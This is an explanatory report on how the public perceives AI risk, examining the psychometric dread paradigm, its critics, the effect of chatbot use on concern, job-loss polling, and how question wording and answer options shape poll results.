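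| Catastrophe | High: it kills many people at once and individuals can't control it | High: it is new and has no precedent | +42 for destroying humanity, +57 for escaping human control |
| Job loss | Low to middling: it is not directly fatal, but workers have little control | Middling: unemployment is familiar, but this cause of it is new | +49 for many jobs, +15 for one's own professional future |
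| Misuse | Low to middling for fraud, high for engineered pathogens | Middling for fraud, an old crime with new methods, and high for pathogens | +68 for misuse by criminals |

The Germans gave misuse the highest risk score of all 71 statements, although catastrophe should be the most frightening of the three based on these positions. In Quinnipiac's forced-choice question, more Americans were also worried about humans misusing AI than about autonomous agents.

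One explanation is that the map describes hazards that already existed, such as handguns in 1978. With AI catastrophe, people also have to decide whether it will happen at all, and the German public leaned towards no. Likelihood can't be the whole explanation, because it was barely related to risk across the 71 statements (a correlation of 0.15, which could be chance), but it might still matter for an event as extreme as extinction. The breadth of "misused by criminals" probably contributed too, since it covers everything from a fake invoice to a bioweapon.

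Job loss fits the method badly for a different reason. Three of the nine scales measure how soon death would occur, how many people the risk kills at once and how likely death is. Unemployment scores low on all three almost by definition. Someone who worries a lot about losing their job and never about food colouring could still rate the two about the same on these scales.

One result in the German survey fits the link between dread and regulation. 45% of respondents chose human control and supervision as the main focus for governing AI. Transparency came second with 13%, and robustness and security got 5%. Lack of control is part of dread risk, so people who dread a technology should want human control over it. But the psychometric scale concerns whether people exposed to a risk can control it themselves, and a law requiring human supervision might give them no more control than they have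 now.

### Whether averaging inflates the result

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the psychometric paradigm looks more successful than it is because researchers average people's ratings before analysing them. Suppose a hazard's dreadfulness shifts everyone's risk rating by the same amount, producing a variance (a measure of spread) of 4 across hazards, and personal quirks add a variance of 12. Dread then explains 4 parts in 16, or 25%, of the variation in individual ratings. Averaging the ratings of 100 people mostly cancels out the quirks, reducing their variance to 0.12. Dread now explains 4 parts in 4.12, or 97%, of the variation in the averages, although it affects each person as much as before. When Sjöberg analysed individual ratings, the standard qualities explained only about a fifth of the variation.

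Brauner and colleagues found that risk and benefit together explained 96% of the variation in the public's overall judgments of AI when they compared statements, but 82% when they compared people. Averaging raises even the 82% figure, because each person's score is a mean over 15 statements. The figures are also high because "useful" and "positive" are nearly the same judgment, with a correlation of 0.90 across the statements. Both figures concern how people judge AI overall, so they don't measure how much dread contributes to perceived risk.

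The best reply to Sjöberg is that averaging suits the question the method was designed for, which is why the public fears some hazards more than others, such as nuclear power more than X-rays. Individual quirks are noise for that question, and averaging removes them. But it also removes the information needed to explain why one person fears AI more than another does. Explaining a high percentage of the variation between hazards is therefore very little evidence that the method can explain differences between people.

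The Basel Risk Norms used different people to rate risk and to rate qualities such as dread. This addresses another possible objection, that people who rate both may make their answers agree simply to be consistent. The nine qualities still explained 82% of the variation in average risk ratings across the 1,004 sources, a figure Hussain and colleagues got by testing their model on risks they had not used to build it. However, the figure is based on averages, so Sjöberg's point still applies.

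The same data give less support to the idea of two axes. Two components accounted for almost 80% of the variation in the nine qualities, as in earlier studies, but the first accounted for most of that and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained only marginally more than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and whether exposed people know about a risk, which should belong to the unknown axis, were at least as closely related to the first component as to the second. The largest replication therefore supports the role of dread but does not clearly show unknown risk to be a separate factor. The choice of hazards may be part of the reason, since 1,004 ordinary words cover a much wider range than 30 technologies and activities.

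### Tampering with nature

Sjöberg also thought the original researchers had left out an important quality, which was whether a hazard involved tampering with nature. When he had people rate this, their answers mattered more for perceived risk than dread did. On this view, people object to genetically modified food more because they think humans shouldn't make it than because they expect it to kill anyone.

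Some of the German ratings fit this idea. People gave higher risk scores to AI that can recreate itself (+52), has its own consciousness (+51) or becomes part of the human body (+49) than to AI that destroys humanity (+42). None of the first three statements mentions death. But each suggests a loss of control, which is part of dread, and Brauner and colleagues did not ask whether the scenarios seemed unnatural. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people to rate the same statements for both dread and unnaturalness.

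Hussain and colleagues found other evidence that the nine scales miss something. They represented each risk by its word associations, using a study in which more than 90,000 people said what came to mind when they saw a word. Adding these associations raised the explained variation from 82% to 91%. Much of the improvement seems to come from the emotions attached to a word and from how common and familiar it is. This supports Sjöberg's complaint that the list of qualities was incomplete, but it isn't evidence that tampering with nature is one of the missing qualities.

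### Whether values come first

A different criticism comes from the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in 1982. They argued that people interpret hazards through stable worldviews, so someone's fears about one technology should resemble their fears about others. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues later developed this into the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to accept or dismiss evidence of a danger depending on whether it suits their values. For example, people who distrust big business will readily believe that its products are dangerous, while those who admire entrepreneurs will suspect that regulators are exaggerating. If so, a high dread rating may result from someone's values rather than being an independent cause of their fear.

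Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment on nanotechnology, which few Americans knew much about. They gave some people balanced facts about its risks and benefits and gave others none. People with different worldviews had similar opinions when they received no facts, but disagreed more when they did. The hazard was the same for everyone, so its qualities alone can't explain the disagreement.

Slovic co-authored that experiment, and the two approaches can be reconciled. The qualities of a hazard can explain why most people fear nuclear power more than bicycles, while values explain why some people fear nuclear power more than their neighbours do. Sjöberg doubted that worldviews explained much even about these differences between people, and he estimated that they explained less than the psychometric qualities did.

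YouGov found that liberals have grown more worried since 2023 about AI ending humanity, while conservatives have not. The qualities of the risk don't easily explain this difference, because extinction is no more fatal or catastrophic than it was in 2023 and would kill both groups alike. Stable values can't explain the change on their own either, because they were presumably there in 2023. The nanotechnology experiment suggests that the two groups may have diverged only after people had heard enough about AI to tell which side of the argument suited their values.

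## Familiarity, personal experience and fear

Newness and poor understanding are both part of unknown risk, so people should fear AI less as they get used to it. Chatbots are a good test of this, because a large share of the public has started using them within a few years.

### More users, but no less concern

Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. The size of the increase is uncertain because Pew reworded the question between the two surveys. But NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows a similar trend using the same question throughout. The share of Americans who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November.

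Concern about AI had already risen in Pew's polls by 2023, when only 18% of adults said they had used ChatGPT. It has stayed flat since, though many more people have tried ChatGPT.

A national trend is a weak test of whether using chatbots calms people, though. If using a chatbot made a person 20 percentage points less likely to be mainly concerned, a large effect, then 16 more users in every 100 adults would lower the national figure by only 3.2 points (0.16 × 20). A few months of alarming news could cancel that out. The flat trend is therefore evidence against a very large calming effect, but it could easily hide a moderate one.

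Young adults fit the theory worst. Landymore, in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, reports that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, more than in any other age group. They were also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Landymore suggests that some of them feel compelled to use AI, and that many people have to use it at work. People who are required to use a chatbot may get used to it without coming to like it.

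People can also become more hopeful and more nervous at the same time. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous rose to 52%.

### Gallup's poll of 37 countries

From April to July 2026, Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries on behalf of Microsoft, which sells AI products. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in every country except the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

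Gallup's results look much more positive than those of Pew's survey of a different set of 37 countries, where concern outweighed excitement almost everywhere. Part of the reason may be that curiosity, the most common feeling in Gallup's poll, seems to have counted as positive, even though people can be curious about something that frightens them.

Worry about AI was highest in the West. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes high levels there, and *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) lists the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta among the most worried countries. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because these are mostly wealthy countries where many people use AI.

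In the United States, 74% of people said they were worried about AI, as did 68% of daily users, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). If about a quarter of Americans use AI daily, as Pew found for chatbots, then roughly 76% of the rest were worried, eight points more than daily users. American daily users were still slightly more likely to be worried than Canadians who had heard of AI, at 64%.

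Wealth and heavy use can't be the whole explanation, because Singapore has both and is one of the most optimistic countries. It had the highest share of daily users in the poll, at 46%. More than 80% of Singaporeans who knew about AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

The pattern among individuals is the opposite of the Western paradox. Diego-Rosell told Gault that people who use AI frequently tend to trust it more and worry about it less. Both patterns can hold at once, as an invented example shows:

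| | Share who use AI | Users who worry | Non-users who worry | Everyone who worries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Country B | 20% | 20% | 30% | 28% |

In both countries, users are 10 points less worried than non-users. Country A has more users, but overall worry is far higher there because something else about the country makes everyone more anxious. An analyst who saw only the first and last columns might wrongly conclude that using AI makes people afraid.

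Diego-Rosell suggests that the "something else" could be a country's general mood, since people who are already stressed may react badly to a new technology. Americans had also heard repeated warnings from AI insiders in the months before Gault's article. Gallup's data can't separate these influences.

### Hearing about AI, using it and understanding it

"Familiarity" can mean having heard of AI, using it, understanding it, or knowing the arguments about its risks. A person can be familiar with AI in one of these ways but not the others. When Gallup designed its questions, Lau and Nugroho (*How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, 2026) expected many people to have heard of AI but never used it.

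How much people have heard about AI has no simple link with how much they fear it. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they had heard or read about AI. A median of 34% had heard a lot, and 14% had heard nothing. About half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya, according to Futurism. Yet Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* doesn't include Japan, Germany or France among the five countries it names where about half of adults were mainly concerned, which were the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Among individuals, those who used the internet less often were more likely to be mainly concerned, but internet use is only a rough guide to how much someone has heard about AI.

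People who use AI more tend to be more enthusiastic about it in general but more worried about some particular harms. In a survey published by Google, 86% of people who used AI "a lot" were mainly excited about it, compared with 69% of all users and 29% of non-users. Gallup (2025) found that Americans who had used five or six AI-enabled products in the past week were more positive than lighter users about AI in medicine, with 63% expecting it to help diagnosis and treatment. They were also more negative about misinformation, which 75% expected AI to make worse.

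Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. The exception was employees with well-structured management. A translator who sees AI's mistakes every day may be less afraid of the technology in general, but more afraid of redundancy because they also see how much of their work it can do.

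Many people also use AI without realizing it. In a Gallup survey of 4,000 US adults, 99% had used a product with AI features in the past week, such as a navigation app or social media feed, but only 64% said they had, according to Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they’re using AI* (2025). So a survey's "non-users" may be people who use AI every day.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people can be good at using AI and still not know about harmful ways in which companies develop it. The researchers showed 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot called Waso went wrong. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that began earlier, such as developers collecting data improperly. This is a reason to be careful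 with self-ratings. In 2026, for example, 70% of Americans told Gallup that they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI.

Knowledge and use may push opinions in opposite directions. Li and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT in which people who knew more about it saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits. But the academic AI experts in the German survey saw less risk than the public did, although they presumably understood AI much better. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may be less likely to make a career of it, which would make experts look calmer even if expertise had no effect on fear.

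### Why comparing users with non-users does not show cause

The same problem affects every comparison between people who use AI and people who don't, because those who already like AI are more likely to try it. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people are excited about AI, the other 50 are concerned, and nobody changes their mind. If 35 of the excited people and 15 of the concerned people start using AI, 70% of users will be excited, compared with 30% of non-users. These are almost exactly Google's figures, which could therefore arise even if using AI had no effect on opinion.

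A third factor, such as occupation, can also produce a link between AI use and fear, in either direction. Makridis writes that AI use raises anxiety about jobs, but people tend to use AI most in jobs where it works well, and those may be the jobs it is most likely to replace. A University of South Carolina survey report found that professionals in knowledge and creative fields, which are more exposed to automation, were especially alert to job losses. They might be just as worried if they had never used a chatbot.

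To measure how using AI affects people's fear of it, researchers could give a chatbot to a random half of a group of non-users, then compare the two halves' fear a few months later. Because the halves were chosen at random, any difference would probably be due to using the chatbot. Interviewing the same people before and after they start using AI is a weaker method, since news in the meantime may also affect their fear.

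### The Harvard event study

Knowing the arguments about AI risk is the only kind of familiarity for which a study measured the same people before and after they heard the arguments. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions afterward.

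*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) asked the audience for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each range.

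That makes the change look bigger than it was. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median is the middle person's answer, so it can jump when only a few people change their answers. For example, if five people answer 30%, 50%, 50%, 70% and 70%, the median is 50%. If one person changes from 50% to 70%, the median rises to 70%, while the average rises from 54% to 58%.

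People who had already heard a lot about the subject changed their answers less:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts came from two people, so it is very weak evidence that experts became less worried. The trend across the other groups is stronger evidence that newcomers' views are easier to change. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose more than other people's.

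The audience was far from typical. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and before the talk 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. One of the study's two authors gave the talk, which was meant to persuade, and the other led the discussion. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers because they could tell what the speaker hoped to hear. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they found the talk unconvincing, the results overstate its effect.

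The study also had no comparison group and no follow-up. Zaller and Feldman's theory predicts that people's answers will shift after an hour of hearing reasons to worry, because those reasons are fresh in their minds. It does not predict that the shift will last. Kestin and Soares would have needed to ask people again some weeks later to find out whether it did.

The increase in fear after the talk might not last. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same probabilities as people who hardly knew them. If learning the arguments raised fear permanently, the well-informed should have given higher probabilities. But the newcomers at such an event may already have been unusually worried, which would hide the difference. The well-informed may also have heard good counterarguments over the years.

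### "Jobs" and "my job"

Personal experience matters in a different way when pollsters ask about work. Far more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than worry about losing their own. Gallup has figures for both in 2025 and 2026:

| What Gallup asked | Who answered | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | Adults | 73% | 79% |
| Whether they worry that technology could make their job obsolete | Workers | 20% | 27% |
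| Whether they think AI or automation is likely to eliminate their job within five years | Workers | 15% | 18% |

The worry figures come from Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, and the five-year forecasts from LatestLY (2026).

Worry about obsolescence has risen twice in a few years. Marketplace (2023) reports that it was fairly flat from 2017 to 2021, then rose seven points to 22% in 2023.

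National pessimism and personal worry both grew between 2025 and 2026, and the gap between them stayed at a little over 50 points. But the gap also reflects differences in what was asked and of whom. The national question asked all adults for a forecast about AI, while the personal question, about obsolescence, asked workers how they felt about technology in general.

Gottfried and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because Pew asked the same people about AI's impact on society and on themselves over the same 20 years. Forty percent expected a negative impact on society and 31% expected one on themselves. The gap was only nine points, though the question covered all impacts, not just jobs.

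Even a large gap can be reasonable. If everyone expects AI to eliminate one job in ten and nobody knows which, 100% of people will forecast fewer jobs, but each should put the chance of losing their own at 10%.

One explanation for any gap beyond this is optimism about oneself, the tendency to think that misfortunes are more likely to happen to other people. Suppose 100 claims clerks at an insurer all expect software to take 40 of their jobs, but each puts their own chance of losing their job at 15%. Those personal estimates add up to only 15 lost jobs, so as a group the clerks must be too optimistic about themselves or too pessimistic about everyone else. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a similar pattern outside work, where most consumers trust themselves to use AI even though it is one of the most distrusted industries that the polling firm Morning Consult tracks.

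The other explanation is that people rely on different sources of information for different risks. In 1984, Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook found that media reports mainly shaped people's judgments about risks to society, while personal experience shaped their judgments about risks to themselves. An electrician who reads about mass layoffs may expect fewer jobs nationally but feel safe in their own job because they have never seen software rewire a house.

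On this account, people who see AI at work should worry more about themselves. SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work* reports that, in Gallup's data, 23% of employees whose organisations had adopted AI thought they were likely to lose their jobs within five years, compared with 18% of all employees. Makridis's finding about frequent users also fits this account. Neither result rules out optimism, however, because companies may adopt AI first where it can replace the most people. To test for optimism, pollsters would have to ask workers how likely they are to lose their own jobs and how likely other people in the same job are to lose theirs, as in the example of the clerks.

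### Which job figure suits which policy question

The public's forecast of national job losses is useful to a government deciding whether to explain the case for economy-wide measures, such as more generous unemployment insurance. Most people already expect jobs to disappear, though this is not evidence that they support any particular measure.

Figures on people's own risk are better for estimating demand for help. A labour department deciding how many retraining places to offer should start with the 18% of workers who think they are likely to lose their jobs within five years, since they have the most reason to apply. The 27% who worry about obsolescence include people who think it is unlikely or far off.

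The department should also check who is in the sample. Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026) found that 23% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI taking their job in 2026. But 28% of the sample did not work, and among those who did, the share was about 32% (23 out of 72). The 32% figure is the right one for a scheme open only to workers, and the 23% figure for estimating how many adults have this worry.

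YouGov has a more suitable question for longer-term decisions, such as what colleges should teach. It has surveyed working Americans repeatedly since January 2021 (Our World in Data, *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, 2026). YouGov asks how worried they are that their "type of work could be automated" within their lifetime (Our World in Data, *How worried are Americans about being automated out of a job?*, 2026). A 60-year-old translator might be very worried about that and still expect to keep working until retirement, so the answers would be a poor guide to how many people need retraining now.

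## How wording and answer options change the result

Poll results can change when a pollster describes the same risk in different words or offers different answers. When only the description changes, researchers call the difference in results a framing effect. The best way to measure one is a split-sample experiment, in which the pollster randomly gives each respondent one of two versions of a question. Comparing polls by two firms provides weaker evidence, because the firms also interview different people at different times. Both kinds of evidence exist for AI, and changing the firm sometimes affects the figures more than changing the wording does.

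### What "AI" brings to mind

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report on a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. In one experiment, each person saw one of four terms at random: AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. They then chose which of ten technologies they thought used it. The list included Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots.

The Center for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe directed, published the detailed results. The term people saw affected how many of them picked each of the ten technologies except social robots. Compared with people who saw "AI", those who saw "automation" picked about one more technology on average, and those who saw "robotics" picked about half a technology fewer.

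Some respondents answered carelessly, for example by not picking industrial robots as a use of robotics. By the Center's estimates, someone who finished the survey in 8 minutes picked about 1.4 fewer technologies than someone who took the median time of 13 minutes, while taking longer than 13 minutes made no difference. Some of the apparent confusion about what AI means may therefore come from people rushing.

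In another experiment, Zhang and Dafoe asked whether AI, robots, or both "require careful management". Overall, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, and the differences between the three versions were small enough to be chance. This is a weak test of wording because hardly anyone would oppose managing a technology carefully.

Support for developing AI depended on what kind of AI people were asked about. Zhang and Dafoe gave everyone a short definition of AI with five examples of current uses, and 41% supported developing it while 22% opposed it. They also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. For that, 31% supported development and 27% opposed it. The two questions are about different things, so this isn't strictly a framing effect, but someone who hears only "AI" has to guess which kind the pollster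 means.

*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter Second Raven, begins with two polls from 2025 that seem to conflict. Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split, by 42% to 41%, on whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults in October 2025, then used an AI interviewer to ask what they had been thinking about when they answered.

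Most had been thinking of tools such as ChatGPT, and most had considered only how AI affects individuals. Those who had also considered society were much more negative:

| What people considered | Share of sample | Agreed that AI has more benefits | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on individuals only | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 20% |

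Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. The interviews can't show this, because they took place after people had answered. Someone who simply dislikes AI might disagree with the statement and then mention job losses to justify that answer. To separate the two explanations, a pollster could ask a random half of the sample about AI's effects on their own lives and the other half about its effects on society.

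The theory also doesn't explain most of the gap between Ipsos and Pew. Even among people who considered society, those who saw more drawbacks led by only 39% to 31%, whereas in Pew's poll people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited by five to one. Pew also asked about the increased use of AI "in daily life", which should have reminded people of the uses they liked. The form of the questions may matter more. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a favourable statement, while Pew let them choose between two opposite feelings or say they felt both equally.

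### Agreeing with opposite statements

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some people agree to be polite, and others because it takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Researchers can detect acquiescence by checking whether the same people agree with two opposite statements.

Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, tested two opposite wordings of a statement on 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, as part of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. According to the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, 71% agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and 37% agreed with the version that replaced "support" with "oppose".

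These add up to 108%, so at least 8% must have agreed with both. (This is approximate, because each figure leaves out people who had no opinion on that statement.) The true share could be much higher if other people disagreed with both. The table shows some combinations that would produce the same two results:

| Agreed with both | Disagreed with both | Consistently for regulation | Consistently against |
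|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0% | 63% | 29% |
| 20% | 12% | 51% | 17% |
| 37% | 29% | 34% | 0% |

The headline figure is 71%, but consistent supporters could therefore make up anywhere from 34% to 63% of respondents. In every row, they lead consistent opponents by 34 points. This lead is more reliable than the 71% because people who agreed with both statements add the same amount to the agreement figure for each, so subtracting one figure from the other removes them.

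Agreeing with both statements isn't always a contradiction either. Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, might agree with one because she supports a law that makes companies test their systems, even if it slows them down, and with the other because she opposes a law that holds back only her own country's companies.

The 71% figure for support of regulation leaves out people with no opinion, which also makes support look broader. When the same survey asked about the pace of AI development, 19% were uncertain. If as many had no opinion about regulation, about 58% of all respondents supported it.

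Reversing a verb can also change answers in a way that acquiescence can't explain. In a 1940 American experiment, interviewers asked some people whether the country should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should "forbid" them. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that about 20 percentage points more people opposed allowing the speeches than favoured forbidding them, though both answers amount to a ban. Acquiescence would have had the opposite effect, because people who tend to say yes would have agreed to forbid the speeches. The usual explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow".

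In the AIMS survey, 63% of respondents agreed that they supported "banning" the development of artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, may have raised that figure, but the harsh verb may have lowered it, so it isn't clear whether 63% is too high or too low.

### Middle answers

A middle answer lets people avoid taking a side. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys about AI, all based on probability samples. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap varied a great deal. It was much larger in the two surveys below that offered a middle answer.

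| Survey | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative answers per positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 52% more concerned | 37% equally concerned and excited | 9% more excited | 5.8 |
| Gallup, May 2026 | 39% more harm | 52% equal harm and good | 9% more good | 4.3 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 55% more harm | Not offered | 34% more good | 1.6 |

The much lower positive share in the first two rows suggests that a middle answer attracts more mild optimists than mild pessimists. If Pew and Quinnipiac had measured the same opinion in the same public, removing Pew's middle answer would have added 3 points to the negative side and 25 to the positive side. The same comparison with Gallup gives 16 and 25. These numbers are rough because the questions differ in other ways. But if the middle answer does attract more mild optimists, a headline that concern outweighs excitement by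 more than five to one would make the public sound gloomier than it is.

Dropping the middle answer doesn't necessarily make the result more accurate. A teacher who loves using a chatbot to plan lessons but worries about pupils cheating with it might be equally excited and concerned. If a pollster makes that teacher choose between the two, the answer will look as firm as anyone else's.

The order of the answers may matter too. Pew Research Center (2026) randomizes the order of the two one-sided answers but always puts the middle answer last. People who read a list on a screen tend to favour the first options, so the 37% might have been slightly higher if the middle answer had come first.

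Negative views led in all five of the high-quality surveys Roser found, which is a safer conclusion than his title's claim that more Americans are negative "no matter how you ask". Two other polls found positive leads, though neither meets his standard for sampling. When Second Raven repeated the Ipsos statement, positive answers led by 50% to 20%. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, 31% more harm than good and 19% an equal amount of each.

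Monmouth University had asked a similar question that January and found almost the reverse of the Rethink Priorities result. Only 9% expected more good than harm, 41% expected more harm than good, and 46% expected equal amounts. Rethink Priorities offered more levels of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly towards one side had less need to choose the middle option. Monmouth had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something more frightening. The two polls differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

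### Describing AI as if it were human

Critics of the AI industry often argue that anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they had human abilities such as thinking, misleads the public about what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes people's opinions.

Researchers asked Americans about AI before and after giving them seven or eight pages of articles to read. The articles covered either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Each set came in two versions. For example, one version included the statement that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other used the phrase "the mechanisms behind them". After excluding people who failed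 a reading test, the researchers had 718 participants across the four groups.

They compared the groups on 13 measures, including people's views on whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would replace workers and who was responsible for its mistakes. They judged the results using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other, which concerned how AI would compare with human teachers.

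There could still be an effect too small for the experiment to detect, and years of reading about machines that "think" might influence people more than a single session. But a pollster probably doesn't need to worry much that one human-sounding verb in a question will distort the result.

Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" set of articles about severe dangers from AI, to check that reading could change opinions at all. Afterwards, these people saw AI's impact on society as less positive (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and were less confident that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor of about 37). But the results on loss of human control were inconclusive.

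The finding on safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so some of the change could have come from the questions. They asked the same question about society both times, which makes that result more convincing. Even so, after reading three articles about danger, some people may have guessed what the researchers expected.

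The articles behind the Doomsday result gave people new reasons to worry rather than describing the same facts differently, so the result isn't a framing effect. It suggests that beginning a question with a warning could influence the answers more than using vivid verbs. But in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, a message about AI's threat to humanity had no effect on people's policy preferences, while information about the risks of an arms race with China slightly reduced support for military investment in AI.

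### Adding a time limit

Zhang and Dafoe's survey asked whether automation and AI would create or destroy more jobs, and randomly gave people a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years, or none. The answers were about the same in all four groups. People may have been stating a general view about machines and jobs and paying little attention to the date. That would help explain why Gallup's ten-year figure for job losses was no lower than Pew's twenty-year figure.

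Time limits seem to matter more for extinction. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction in the next 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. In YouGov's poll that same month, which set no time limit, 44% called extinction very or somewhat likely. The gap between 9% and 22% may be larger than a split-sample experiment would have found, because Rethink Priorities asked everyone about both periods. People who had just answered about 10 years would notice that 50 years was longer.

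### Do Americans want AI to slow down?

Pollsters have asked about slowing AI in many different ways, so the topic is a good test of how much wording and answer options matter. The table includes results from the AIMS survey, reported in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024).

| Poll | What people judged | In favour of slowing or restraint | Other answers |
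|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Fortune, October 2026 | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | What US AI companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | 23% chose one of two other options or gave no opinion |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Requiring independent safety standards, even if this slows AI | 86% support | 9% oppose |
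| AIMS, in Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | The pace of AI development | 49% too fast | 30% fine, 2.5% too slow, 19% uncertain |
| AIMS, in Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | A six-month pause, after reading its backers' argument | 69% support | |
| AIMS, in Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | A six-month pause, after reading its critics' argument | 66% support | |
| YouGov, in Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | A pause, in three versions | 58–61% support | 19–23% oppose |
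| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | A pause, after reading both sides' views | 51% support | 25% oppose, 20% neutral, 4% don't know |

The AP-NORC poll asked people to judge how fast AI was developing, not what anyone should do about it. Someone might think AI is moving too fast but oppose slowing it because China could take the lead. Quinnipiac asked what American companies should do, and 77% wanted them to slow down or stop. If both polls describe the same public, at least 13% of Americans want companies to slow down or stop but don't say that AI is developing too fast. One possible explanation is that one of Quinnipiac's answers mentioned safety, which gave people a reason to want a slower pace.

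A third kind of question about pace, easily confused with these two, is whether AI is developing faster than people expected. In March, a slight majority told the Quinnipiac University Poll that it was, but people can be surprised by fast progress and still be pleased about it.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans in its September 2026 poll wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, too, more people chose slowing than stopping. But offering both answers probably reduced support for stopping. Without "slow down" as an option, some of the 47% who chose it would have had to choose between stopping and an option they liked even less. Stopping would have had a majority if 21 of those 47 points had moved to it. Quinnipiac's version of stopping was also temporary, lasting only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.

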